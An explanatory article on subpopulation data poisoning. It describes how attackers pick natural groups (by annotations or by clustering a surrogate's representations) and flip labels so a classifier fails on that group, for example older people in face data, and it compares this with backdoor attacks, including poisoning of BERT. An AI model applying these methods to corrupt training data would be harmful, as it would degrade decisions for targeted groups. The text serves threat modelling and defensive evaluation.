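# Subpopulation data poisoning: how it works, how to test for it, and why it is hard to defend against

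## What data poisoning is and where subpopulation attacks fit

Subpopulation data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone adds wrongly labelled or specially crafted examples to a model's training data, so that the trained model makes mistakes on one natural group of inputs and behaves normally on the rest. The attacker does nothing after training. For example, after a successful attack, a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of faces might have about the same overall accuracy as before but misclassify a large share of people over 60, including people whose photographs the attacker never saw.

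### How a classifier learns

A training set consists of examples, each pairing an input (a photograph, a row in a table, a piece of text) with a label. The model uses adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, to compute a probability for each possible label of an input. A loss function measures how poorly these probabilities match the label in the data. For classification, the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that label. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

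Training lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step the training program draws a random batch of examples and computes the gradient, the direction in which the batch's loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a little the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\text{batch}, \theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. One full pass over the training set is an epoch.

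This procedure doesn't check whether labels are true, and it gives the most weight to labels that the model considers improbable. With cross-entropy, each example pushes up the model's score for its label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives that label. If the model gives a face's correct label a probability of 0.99, that example pushes with a strength of only 0.01. The same face with the wrong label pushes toward that label with a strength of 0.99. A mislabelled example therefore has a large effect at first, until correctly labelled faces like it begin to counteract it.

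Developers can train a model from scratch, starting from random parameters and training all of them. A common alternative is transfer learning, where they adapt a model already trained on a large general dataset. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two versions of transfer learning. Last-layer transfer trains only the final layer, while fine-tuning transfer starts from the pretrained parameters and trains them all. With VGG-16, a standard image network, last-layer transfer trains about 8,000 parameters and fine-tuning trains 134 million. When assessing a pipeline, it helps to find out early which method it uses, because how much a few odd examples can change a model probably depends on how much of the model is being trained.

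### Training on the wrong objective

Poisoning is any attack that works through the training stage. (An evasion attack, by contrast, leaves training alone and doctors the input that a finished model receives.) In the simplest case the attacker contributes m poison points to a training set of n clean ones, and the learner then minimises the average loss over both:

$$\frac{1}{n+m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(x^p_j,y^p_j)\right)$$

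The algorithm still works correctly and finds parameters that fit its data well, but the data now include m examples that an attacker chose to produce particular parameters.

A small share of the whole training set can be a large share of one subpopulation's data. Suppose the face classifier has 20,000 training photographs, 400 of them showing people over 60, and the attacker adds another 400 photographs of people over 60, labelled with the wrong gender. The poison then makes up half of the photographs of older people but only about 2% of the enlarged training set, which could pass for ordinary labelling error.

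NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known data poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers used fake suspicious network traffic to mislead a system that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Training sets have since grown too large for anyone to inspect record by record, and much of the data comes from strangers. Jagielski and colleagues give two examples: GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on web pages shared by Reddit users, and the word-prediction models that Google trains on data from Android phones.

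Attackers also differ in how much they control. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the now usual terms "dirty-label" and "clean-label". In a dirty-label attack, the attacker chooses both the input and its label, while in a clean-label attack they can make only minor changes to existing examples, whose labels stay correct. The basic subpopulation attack is dirty-label because it gives ordinary members of the group a wrong label.

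### What the attacker wants to break

Jagielski and colleagues describe every poisoning attack by two sets of inputs, one on which the attacker wants the model to fail and one on which the attacker wants its behavior unchanged. The established kinds of attack differ in which inputs belong to each set.

An availability attack tries to degrade a model's performance on all inputs. In an early case cited by NIST, attackers supplied training messages that were labeled "spam" but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the spam filter then blocked legitimate mail. An availability attack on the face classifier would make it perform badly for everyone. Such broad damage is easy to see, and NIST notes that operators can usually detect these attacks by monitoring standard performance metrics. The attacks also tend to need a lot of poisoned data, usually roughly 10% or 20% of the training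 set according to Jagielski and colleagues.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to misclassify a few specific inputs known in advance, such as one photograph of one person. An attacker who controls labels can do this very easily by inserting several examples with the desired wrong label, so researchers mostly study targeted attacks in the harder clean-label setting. Jagielski and colleagues report that existing methods needed on the order of 50 poison points to change the prediction on a single test input when the network was trained end to end (in all its layers). The effect is also local, so the model may well classify a second photograph of the same person correctly.

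A backdoor attack teaches the model to fail on any input that carries a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses, while behaving normally on other inputs. The first such attack on modern neural networks, BadNets in 2017, put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a target class; the network then assigned that class to images with the patch. For faces, the trigger can be a physical object, and NIST mentions a study that used sunglasses and earrings. Older accounts say that backdoors require a lot of poisoned data, and Severi and Oprea (2021) point out in their lecture notes, *Poisoning attacks*, that the BadNets experiments start at 10% of the training set. A more recent backdoor attack by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues uses 1%.

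### Between one input and all of them

A subpopulation attack tries to make a model fail only on a chosen group of natural inputs. The attacker defines the group with a filter function, a rule that determines whether any given input belongs to it. The attack is a targeted attack if the group contains a single photograph and an availability attack if it contains every face. A group such as "people over 60" falls between these extremes, which is why Jagielski and colleagues call their attack an interpolation between the two.

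Severi and Oprea illustrate the mechanism with a linear model that separates two labels with a straight line. At first, the model gives an orange and a blue cluster of points one label and a green cluster the other. The attacker adds more points from the orange cluster to the training set, with the green cluster's label. After retraining, the model gives most of the orange cluster that label. The attacker doesn't need access to the orange points that the model later misclassifies, only to similar ones.

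The main practical difference from a targeted attack is that a subpopulation attacker aims at a distribution rather than a known set of points, as Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Fragile Giants*. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, consider this a more realistic objective. For example, someone who wants a system to fail for older people is unlikely to know which older people will appear, or in which photographs.

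Subpopulation attacks differ from availability attacks mostly in being harder to notice. In the invented example, people over 60 are 2% of the data. If accuracy on them fell from 95% to 45% and nothing else changed, overall accuracy would fall by one percentage point, which an operator could easily attribute to a different random seed. So NIST's reassurance about standard metrics does not apply to subpopulation attacks, at least when the group is small and the metrics are computed over the whole test set.

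Measuring accuracy for each group helps, but it can't establish that poisoning caused a failure, because models also fail on groups without any attacker. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained ordinary image classifiers on clean data and compared their average accuracy with their accuracy on the worst-performing group the researchers had defined. On photographs of birds, average accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On celebrity faces, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. A face classifier that does badly on older people may be poisoned, or it may have seen too few of them in training. To attribute the failure to poisoning, an evaluator needs a comparison, ideally the same pipeline trained on data known to be clean.

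Surveys do not give subpopulation attacks their own category. NIST and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) both discuss them under targeted poisoning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* also sorts attacks by whether they affect a single instance, a single pattern, a single class, or many classes at once. None of these quite fits an attack on people over 60 in a gender classifier, since that group makes up only part of each class. Calling such an attack targeted is reasonable, because the attacker does have a target, but the label can mislead someone choosing a defence. A method said to stop targeted poisoning may have been tested only against attacks on a few fixed test images, and success in those tests is little evidence that it would stop an attack that has to work on unseen members of a whole group.

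### Where the idea came from

Two papers from Northeastern University in Boston share the title *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. The earlier one, by Jagielski, Hand and Oprea, is a short workshop paper from NeurIPS 2019, a machine-learning conference. It builds on an observation from algorithmic fairness research that when a dataset is very diverse and the model complex enough, performance on one group can become uncorrelated with performance on another. Fairness researchers treat this as a defect to repair, but Jagielski, Hand and Oprea saw that an attacker could exploit it. If a model handles a group more or less separately, an attacker should be able to degrade its performance on that group without affecting the others.

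They had finance in mind, where consumer behaviour varies widely and datasets are very large, but the paper contains no banking data. Its only experiments train a small neural network, with ten hidden units, to predict from census records who earns at least 50,000 dollars a year. The network reached 83.5% accuracy before poisoning. The attacks never added more than 2.3% to the training set, and in the most striking one, 78 poison points cut accuracy on one group from 100% to under 8%.

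Not every group makes a good target, which the paper illustrates with two circles drawn on a scatter of points. A linear classifier could get the points in one circle wrong without harming any other prediction. Any line that misclassified the points in the other circle would also change the predictions for a significant fraction of the points outside it. Because groups differ in this way, choosing one was part of the attack from the beginning.

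Matthew Jagielski, Giorgio Severi, Niklas Pousette Harger and Alina Oprea released the fuller paper in 2020 and presented it in 2021 at ACM CCS, a leading computer-security conference. They extended the attack to images and text, and to networks with more than a hundred million parameters. They also added methods for optimising the poison, tested existing defences, and proved that under certain assumptions no defence can work. Most later work on the subject builds on this paper or challenges part of it.

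### The datasets

Nearly all the evidence comes from a handful of public benchmark datasets, none of which anyone built for studying poisoning.

- UCI Adult holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, and the task, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) page, is to predict whether a person's income exceeds 50,000 dollars a year. Groups come straight from the columns, such as race, gender and education. (Gupta and colleagues describe it as data about people with loans, which is a slip.)
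- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny colour images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes. It has no annotations finer than the class, so researchers usually find groups in it by clustering.
- UTKFace contains over 20,000 photographs of faces. The dataset's own page, *UTKFace*, lists labels for age (0 to 116), gender and ethnicity. Jagielski and colleagues use it for gender classification and leave out children under 15.
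- IMDB is a set of 50,000 film reviews, which a model has to sort into positive and negative.
- CelebA is a large collection of celebrity photographs with annotations such as hair colour and age. Sagawa and colleagues train models to recognise blond hair and use gender to define the groups; of their 162,770 training images, only 1,387 show blond men. Gupta and colleagues turn this round, predicting gender and using hair colour among the features that define groups, so results from the two set-ups are not directly comparable.
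- CivilComments consists of about 1.8 million online comments from a comment-hosting platform that closed in 2017 and released its archive for research, as *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) recounts. The task is to detect toxicity, which Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, define as rudeness or disrespect that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Some 450,000 comments also carry labels for the identities they mention, and these supply the groups.
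- Waterbirds is artificial. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one set of photographs and pasted them onto land or water backgrounds from another, mostly matching the bird to its habitat. The model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land, and that is the group on which models tend to fail.

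## Setting out the threat model, and how it differs from backdoor poisoning

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. An evaluator has to define it before testing, because a pipeline may withstand someone who posts a few false reviews on a public website but fail against someone who can edit the training database. Most later work on subpopulation attacks starts from the threat model set out by Jagielski and colleagues.

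### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in this model publishes poison points and waits for developers to collect them along with a much larger amount of honest data. The attacker can add a small number of points and choose the input and label of each. They cannot see the training set, or change or remove anything already in it. They also cannot see the finished model's parameters or change the inputs that people later submit to it.

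The attacker has an auxiliary dataset and enough computing power to train a model comparable to the victim's. They also know the loss function, which is cross-entropy in all the experiments, and at first they know the architecture (the type and arrangement of the network's layers). This lets them train a stand-in for the victim's model and study which groups it treats separately.

In the current edition of its taxonomy, NIST calls this kind of partial knowledge "gray-box", between white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, and black-box attackers, who know almost nothing. Of the attacker capabilities NIST lists, a subpopulation attacker needs control over some training data, including its labels, but doesn't need to control the model, the source code or the test inputs, or to query the model.

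Jagielski and colleagues later drop the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture. They formed groups of CIFAR-10 images using one network, ResNet-50, and attacked another, a fully fine-tuned VGG-16. Target damage on the five worst-hit groups averaged about 16%, with at most 2% collateral damage. They conclude, fairly, that knowing the architecture helps but isn't necessary. It helps a lot, though. When the attacker formed the groups with the victim's own architecture, the corresponding figure was 62% at a poisoning rate of 1. With the wrong architecture, raising the rate from 0.5 to 2 made almost no difference.

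Gupta and colleagues study an attacker who instead flips the labels of examples already in the training set. Each flip adds a wrong label and removes a right one. If a group has 400 clean examples, an attacker who adds points must add 400 mislabeled points to make half the group's labels wrong, while one who flips labels needs to flip only 200. Results from the two kinds of attack are therefore not comparable at the same α.

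### The formal definition

Formally, a subpopulation attack consists of a filter function F, which returns 1 for inputs in the targeted group and 0 for all others, and a set of poison points D_p. Let 𝒟 be the distribution of natural inputs x with their true labels y. Suppose the developer trains one model on the clean data alone and another on the clean data plus D_p. For each input, let e_clean be 1 if the first model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let e_poisoned record the same for the second model. The two kinds of damage, as Jagielski and colleagues define them, are then

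$$\text{Target}(F,D_p)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[e_{\text{poisoned}}-e_{\text{clean}}\;\big|\;F(x)=1\big]$$

$$\text{Collateral}(F,D_p)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[e_{\text{poisoned}}-e_{\text{clean}}\;\big|\;F(x)=0\big]$$

𝔼 is the average over the inputs that meet the condition after the bar. An input counts as +1 if only the poisoned model gets it wrong, −1 if only the clean model does, and 0 otherwise. The average over the group is the rise in the group's error rate, which is the target damage. The same average over all other inputs is the collateral damage. The attacker wants to use few poison points to cause large target damage and close to zero collateral damage.

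Any wrong answer counts as damage here. For an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as lorries labelled as horses, the definition would count only that answer.

The fall in overall accuracy is a weighted sum of the two measures, where γ is the group's weight:

$$\text{overall drop}=\gamma\cdot\text{Target}+(1-\gamma)\cdot\text{Collateral}$$

When the group is small, collateral damage makes up most of this sum. In one experiment with a fine-tuned face classifier, Jagielski and colleagues used about 38 poison points per group at α = 1. Target damage averaged 38.5% over the five worst-hit groups, and collateral damage averaged 2.9%. A group of 38 in 7,000 training photographs has a weight of roughly 0.5%, so the target damage would lower overall accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, while the collateral damage would lower it by nearly 3. An operator watching overall accuracy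 would therefore be more likely to notice the collateral damage than the target damage.

Collateral damage was lower on the other datasets, mostly around 1.4%. For one film-review model it was slightly negative, meaning accuracy outside the group improved, probably because of ordinary variation between training runs. Gupta and colleagues' definition allows for such variation by averaging over the models that training might produce as well as over inputs.

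Both measures have to come from test data that neither the developer nor the attacker used. A large network can memorise the poison points and still classify new members of the group correctly, so a failed attack would look successful if it were measured on the attacker's own points. Measuring collateral damage on the clean training examples could understate it, because a model may keep fitting those examples while getting worse on new ones.

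The definition also covers the two extremes described earlier. In an availability attack, F returns 1 for every input, so target damage is the rise in overall error and no inputs are left on which to measure collateral damage. In a targeted attack on a single known input, the group has no unseen members to which the damage could carry over.

### How backdoor poisoning differs

Jagielski and colleagues write the distribution on which a backdoored model fails as Pert(𝒟), where Pert adds the trigger to a natural input. The attacker wants the model to behave normally on all of 𝒟. If the trigger is an artificial patch, no filter function over natural inputs can describe the attack, because the triggered inputs don't occur naturally.

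A model with a backdoor can pass every test on natural data, no matter how finely the evaluator divides the results by group. But a successful subpopulation attack has to cause errors on natural inputs, so a test set with enough correctly labelled members of the targeted group will reveal them. Jagielski and colleagues call their attacks "extremely stealthy", and the poison itself may be, since it consists of a few ordinary-looking examples. The finished model, however, is easier to detect than a backdoored one if the evaluator knows which group to check.

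The backdoor attacker or an accomplice must also put the trigger on each input they want the model to get wrong, whereas a subpopulation attacker needs to do nothing after training. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) argue that this makes patch-style backdoors weaker than evasion, because someone able to alter the input could fool an unpoisoned model with a specially computed distortion. Their argument does not account for the convenience of a trigger, which can be a sticker that works on every stop sign, with no need to compute a new distortion for each photograph.

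A backdoor attacker controls where the harm falls by choosing when the trigger appears. The attacker often benefits directly, as when a malware author gets a malicious file past a filter. A subpopulation attack harms the whole group for as long as the model is in use. In the census-income task, an attack at α = 2 cut accuracy for Black women who were high-school graduates from 91.4% to 76.7%. A lender using such a model would make more mistakes about these women, even if the attacker never had contact with them.

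Backdoors give the attacker finer control over the outcome than subpopulation attacks do. In the lecture slides *Seminar in Computer Security*, Oprea (2023) describes two versions of the original BadNets attack. One makes the model assign all triggered images of a chosen class to a single wrong class, and the other shifts every class to the next one. In a traffic-sign experiment, the model classified a stop sign with the trigger as a speed limit sign. For subpopulation attacks, Jagielski and colleagues report that no group fell to zero accuracy even at α = 2, and Oprea lists as a limitation that the method works well on a few groups but fails on many. NIST overstates the case when it writes that the attack "generalizes to all samples in a subpopulation".

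Backdoors have two further advantages. In the BadNets experiments, the neurons that responded to the trigger appeared to survive when a model trained on American traffic signs was retrained on Swedish ones. Backdoors can also be clean-label, meaning that the poisoned examples are correctly labeled, although NIST notes that these attacks typically need more poison. Oprea counts the subpopulation attack's need for wrong labels as a weakness.

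The subpopulation attack usually needs less poison than a backdoor because its target is small. In one face-classification experiment, 29 poison points in a training set of 7,000, or about 0.4%, raised the error on the worst-hit group by 50 percentage points. The lower of the backdoor poisoning rates mentioned earlier was 1%. But a subpopulation attack on a larger group can need more poison than a backdoor. At α = 1, attacking a group that makes up 10% of the data takes poison equal to 10% of the clean training set, while a backdoor at 1% can affect any input to which the attacker adds the trigger.

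A defender can search for a backdoor by looking for a repeated pattern in the training data or trying to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. A subpopulation attack has no trigger, so the defender can instead look for a concentration of wrong labels among similar examples, or a drop in one group's accuracy compared with a model trained on clean data.

### The paper's comparison table

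Jagielski and colleagues compare their attack with four others they consider similar. The table below reproduces their verdicts, with the column headings spelled out.

| Attack | Kinds of data | Works without the exact training data | Works on unaltered inputs | Works on inputs unknown to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | Images | Yes | Yes | No |
| Federated targeted attack | Images, text | Yes | Yes | No |
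| Reflection backdoor | Images | Yes | No | Yes |
| Composite backdoor | Images, text | No | No | Yes |
| Subpopulation attack | Images, text, tables | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the subpopulation attack has a "yes" in all of the last three columns. The table is a useful summary, but some entries overstate or understate what a method can do. The targeted-poisoning row covers two attacks, Koh and Liang's and Witches' Brew. Jagielski and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that Koh and Liang assume full knowledge of the training set, so the first "yes" in that row fits only Witches' Brew. The kinds of data listed are those researchers had tried with each method, but backdoors are not limited to them. NIST cites backdoors in audio and malware detection. The table has no column for label control, where backdoors can have the advantage. The "no" for the federated attack is open to dispute.

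### Triggers that occur naturally

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a central server, which averages them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked this process to make the shared model classify certain cars as birds. They chose three features already present in CIFAR-10: green paint (30 images), racing stripes (21) and a vertically striped wall behind the car (12). They call these semantic backdoors because the model misclassifies unaltered images.

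In the green-car attack, one malicious participant trained on 27 images of green cars labelled as birds, mixed with 640 ordinary images, and multiplied its update by 100 so that averaging wouldn't dilute it. After a single round, the shared model classified almost all the green cars in the test images as birds. Without the multiplication, the poisoned data had no such effect in one round. Most of the attack's effect therefore came from control over the model update, which the subpopulation attacker doesn't have.

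Bagdasaryan and colleagues kept three images of each kind, including green cars, out of the attacker's training data and tested the attack on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of them. Three cars are only weak evidence about green cars in general, but Jagielski and colleagues are not quite right to say that this work did not check whether the attack carried over to held-out green cars.

A more important difference is that Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave images with the chosen feature only to the attacker. Honest participants had no correctly labelled green cars to counteract the poison, so α has no finite value, because its denominator is the number of clean examples in the group. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that the attack also succeeds when honest participants hold similar images, but that its effect then fades sooner.

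Whether to call this a backdoor or a subpopulation attack depends mostly on whether the trigger appears in inputs nobody has tampered with. Green cars appear in such inputs, so a filter function can select them, and an attack that makes a model call them birds meets the definition of a subpopulation attack with a chosen wrong label. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also allow for triggers that only the attacker has, such as a special hat, which let the attacker control when the model fails, as with any other backdoor.

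Official terminology doesn't yet account for this. NIST defines a backdoor pattern as "a transformation or insertion applied to a data sample" and says that backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data. That describes patches well but leaves out green cars. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) separates artificial from semantic backdoors and uses green cars as its example of the semantic kind. Usage also varies among researchers. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), the "semantics-based natural triggers" are realistic edits, made with an image-editing model, that add black sunglasses to people in existing photographs. Those inputs have been altered, but many people wear sunglasses, and if the model also fails on ordinary photographs of them, they form a harmed group whatever the attacker intended.

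Edge-case backdoors are even closer to subpopulation attacks. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) describes one in which the poison is Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks. The paper also uses the striped-wall trigger. For that attack, the researchers removed all images with striped walls from the honest participants' data and from the test set, so an ordinary test score can't show the failure. Something similar can happen by accident when a group is so rare that a test set contains none of its members.

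Reflection and composite backdoors look natural, but the attacker usually has to alter the input. A reflection backdoor adds a faint reflection to a photograph, like one in a window pane. A composite backdoor combines harmless features from different classes, for example by adding a certain face to a picture. Jagielski and colleagues count both as requiring changes at inference time. This may not always hold for composite triggers, since an unaltered photograph could presumably contain the same combination of ordinary features. The photographs that do would then be a small natural group.

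### Which assumptions are realistic

The assumption that an attacker can add points without changing existing ones fits datasets gathered from many sources. Zhao and colleagues say poison can enter through open datasets, web scraping and outside data vendors. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training. But it describes real incidents involving Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from what users sent them.

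The VirusTotal incident resembles a subpopulation attack, although NIST doesn't call it one. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to make classifiers mislabel that family. A malware family is a natural group, and the attacker presumably wanted to affect its future members as well as the submitted files.

It is less safe to assume that the attacker controls the labels. The assumption is realistic when the label comes with the data, as when the author of a film review also gives the star rating. It is much less realistic when the developer pays people to label images, since competent annotators would correct most of the attacker's labels. NIST gives malware as another case where the attacker may not control the labels, because they often come from antivirus software rather than from whoever submits the file.

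Assuming the attacker has an auxiliary dataset is reasonable for public photographs or reviews but harder to justify for a bank's loan records. The benchmark experiments also favor the attacker. Jagielski and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images evenly, so the victim and the attacker each had 25,000 images from the same source. Real attackers would often have less data, or data that differs from the victim's.

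The number of poison points is small because the benchmarks are small. For a given α, the attacker needs α·γ·n points, where n is the size of the clean training set. The 400 poison photographs in the earlier example of people over 60 would become 400,000 if the training set held 20 million photographs. An attacker who can't see the training set doesn't know n exactly, and has to guess how much poison is enough. Training on a random sample of the collected data would weaken the attack little, because sampling removes poison and clean examples in about the same proportion and leaves α roughly unchanged. Removing duplicates or checking labels could weaken it more.

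### What to settle before testing

An evaluator working on a private copy of a pipeline should write down the following before training any poisoned model:

- Which data sources an outsider could contribute to, whether contributors also supply the labels, and whether the simulated attacker adds examples or flips existing labels.
- What the attacker knows. Their auxiliary data should be separate from both the training and the test data, and it is worth running at least one test in which they guess the architecture wrong.
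- The filter function, which should apply in the same way to the training, auxiliary and test data.
- Whether any wrong answer counts as success or only a particular one.
- The values of α to try, along with the number of poison points each implies at the real size of the training set.
- How many clean and poisoned training runs to compare, with only the poison and the random seed changing between them.
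- How much target damage would count as a failure of the pipeline, how much collateral damage an operator would notice, and how many test examples the group has. With only ten, each additional error changes the measured target damage by ten percentage points.

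## Choosing groups and measuring damage from flipped labels

An attacker, or a researcher simulating one, has to choose a group and write a filter function for it. Jagielski and colleagues do this with either FeatureMatch, which uses annotations that come with the data, or ClusterMatch, which uses natural clusters in the data and needs no annotations. Both methods use only the attacker's auxiliary dataset.

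### FeatureMatch: groups from annotations

The attacker picks some annotated features, chooses a value for each, and defines the group as every example with all those values. In the 2019 workshop paper, for instance, Jagielski, Hand and Oprea describe a filter that returns 1 when a census record lists the person's race as Black and gender as male, and 0 otherwise.

For UCI Adult, Jagielski and colleagues combined education level, race and gender, and discarded groups with fewer than 10 or more than 100 members. For UTKFace, they combined five race categories with four age bands (15–30, 30–45, 45–60, and 60 and over), giving 20 possible groups. The annotations that define the groups don't have to be inputs to the model. The UCI Adult model takes race and gender as input columns, but the face classifier receives only pixels.

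FeatureMatch is the natural choice for an evaluator who already knows which groups matter, such as those that discrimination law protects. Its drawback is that the model may represent people who share an annotation very differently, which makes them harder to attack as a group.

### ClusterMatch: groups from the model's own representation

ClusterMatch starts from what a trained network treats as similar. The attacker does the following:

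1. Train a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim's model, on the auxiliary dataset.
2. Run every auxiliary example through the surrogate and record the outputs of one layer, h(x). This list of numbers is the model's internal representation of the example.
3. Shorten the list with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the representations vary most and drops the rest. Jagielski and colleagues kept ten.
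4. Run k-means on the shortened lists. This algorithm places k centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the assignments settle. The experiments mostly used k = 100.
5. Pick one cluster, t, as the target.

If P is the PCA projection and c₁ to c_k are the centres, the filter function is

$$F(x)=1 \;\text{ if }\; \arg\min_j \lVert P\,h(x)-c_j\rVert = t,\quad\text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

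The same function sorts new inputs, so an evaluator can use it to find the group's members in the test set.

The method does not specify how to make the choice in step 5. In the experiments, Jagielski and colleagues attacked many clusters and reported the ones that suffered the most damage. A real attacker would have to guess the most vulnerable cluster beforehand, presumably by testing the attack on the surrogate.

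The clusters are only partly interpretable. In UTKFace, one cluster contains mainly older white men and another mainly older white women. A third mixes bearded men, darker-skinned men and possibly some white men photographed in poor light. An evaluator therefore has to look at a cluster's members before deciding whether failure on it would matter. ClusterMatch is suited to data without fine-grained annotations and to finding the weakest point in a pipeline. An attacker with a rough goal, such as disrupting street-sign recognition, could also use it to choose the most vulnerable cluster of signs.

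### Why separation matters, and which settings help

Jagielski and colleagues expect the wrong labels to cause the target damage and the filter function to keep collateral damage low. As with the two circles described earlier, the network can learn a wrong label for a group that lies apart from other inputs without changing its other answers. If the group shares its region with other inputs, learning the wrong label changes some of those answers too.

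Clustering doesn't guarantee low collateral damage, although this reasoning is plausible. In the workshop experiments on census data, collateral damage reached 3.1% for the most damaged cluster, compared with 0.9% for the most damaged annotated group. This may be partly because the clusters came from the raw input columns rather than a network's representation.

Jagielski and colleagues clustered CIFAR-10 images on their raw pixels and on each of four layers of a small convolutional network, then averaged the target damage over the five worst-hit clusters. The average was 18.7% for raw pixels and 29.0%, 31.3%, 30.5% and 32.7% for layers 1 to 4. They describe the increase as monotonic, which is true for the ten worst clusters but not for the five worst, where layer 3 is slightly below layer 2. Most of the increase comes from switching from raw pixels to layer 1, and the differences among the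 later layers are small enough to be noise.

The number of clusters mattered less, with little difference between 50, 100, 200 and 400. Still, very large clusters make the attack visible in overall accuracy, and very small ones contain too few inputs to be worth attacking. Damage to small clusters is also hard to measure, because with 400 clusters the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images average only 25 per cluster.

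### Flipping the labels

After choosing a group, the attacker creates the poison by label flipping. They take group members from the auxiliary dataset, give them all the same wrong label, and add them to the training set. When there are more than two classes, Jagielski and colleagues choose the wrong label with the highest loss, which is the one the model assigns the lowest probability for that group. The attacker doesn't change the inputs, so the method works equally well for images, text and tables.

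Suppose a cluster contains 120 of the 25,000 CIFAR-10 training images, nearly all of them horses. The attacker adds α × 120 other pictures from the same cluster, labelled "frog":

| α | Poison points added | Share of the enlarged training set | Share of the group's labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 0.24% | 33% |
| 1 | 120 | 0.48% | 50% |
| 2 | 240 | 0.95% | 67% |

The attack works by concentrating wrong labels in one small region of the data. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) covers wrong labels spread over the whole training set instead. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 20% poisoning lowered the accuracy of a logistic regression model by about 7 points and that of a random forest by less than 1. Correct labels still outnumber wrong ones almost everywhere in such a dataset. In the horse example, poisoning less than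 1% of the data is enough for wrong labels to outnumber correct ones in the targeted region.

At high α, an attacker can run out of distinct poison points. In these benchmarks the auxiliary dataset is the same size as the training set, so it also contains about 120 members of the cluster. At α = 2 the attacker needs 240 poison points, so the workshop version of the algorithm reuses examples, and about half the poison consists of copies.

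Gupta and colleagues flip labels already in the training set, and they set the strength of the attack by the resulting ratio of wrong to right labels in the group. At a ratio of 2, they flip two-thirds of the group's labels. Adding poison at α = 2 produces the same ratio, but the resulting group is three times as large.

### How much damage it did

The table gives the target damage, in percentage points, that Jagielski and colleagues measured on their smaller models. The first number in each cell is the average over the five worst-hit groups, and the number in brackets is the damage to the worst-hit group. BERT is a language model with about 110 million parameters. They trained only its final block and a classifier.

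| Dataset and model | Groups | Clean accuracy | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | Clusters | 80.3% | 16.3 (23.6) | 32.7 (34.8) | 48.0 (53.5) |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, last layer trained | Clusters | 84.6% | 9.4 (22.2) | 13.2 (22.2) | 33.5 (55.6) |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, last layer trained | Annotated | 84.6% | 9.4 (40.0) | 14.0 (40.0) | 19.2 (40.0) |
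| IMDB, BERT, final block trained | Clusters | 88.9% | 1.4 (3.8) | 2.9 (4.9) | 6.1 (20.3) |
| UCI Adult, ten hidden units | Clusters | 83.7% | 19.1 (33.3) | 34.3 (37.5) | 36.7 (66.7) |
| UCI Adult, ten hidden units | Annotated | 83.7% | 14.3 (31.1) | 21.0 (46.7) | 19.5 (25.0) |

CIFAR-10 gave the clearest result. Damage rose steadily, and the worst-hit group was not far from the average of five. The attack mostly failed on this small IMDB model. Even at α = 2, one group accounted for most of the average damage, and the other four lost only about 2.6 points each.

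The larger models, in which training adjusted every layer, suffered more despite being more accurate to begin with. On IMDB at α = 2, the average over the five worst-hit groups was 30.3 points, compared with 6.1 for the small model, and the worst group lost 50.6. On CIFAR-10 at α = 1 the average was about 62 points, compared with 32.7. For UTKFace, Jagielski and colleagues also report averages over a set of ten groups at all three rates. Label flipping cost the last-layer model 3.2, 8.4 and 12.2 points, and the fully trained one 13.4, 23.5 and 31.8. (A later section takes up why model size matters, and the one after this looks at whether optimised poison does better.)

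The reported collateral damage was small, but Jagielski and colleagues tabulate it only for α = 1. For the small CIFAR-10 network, it averaged 1.4% over the five worst-hit groups. For α = 2, their text gives figures only for IMDB, where collateral damage never exceeded 0.16% for the small model and 0.99% for the large one. They therefore give no collateral figure for images or census records to compare with the largest target damage in the table.

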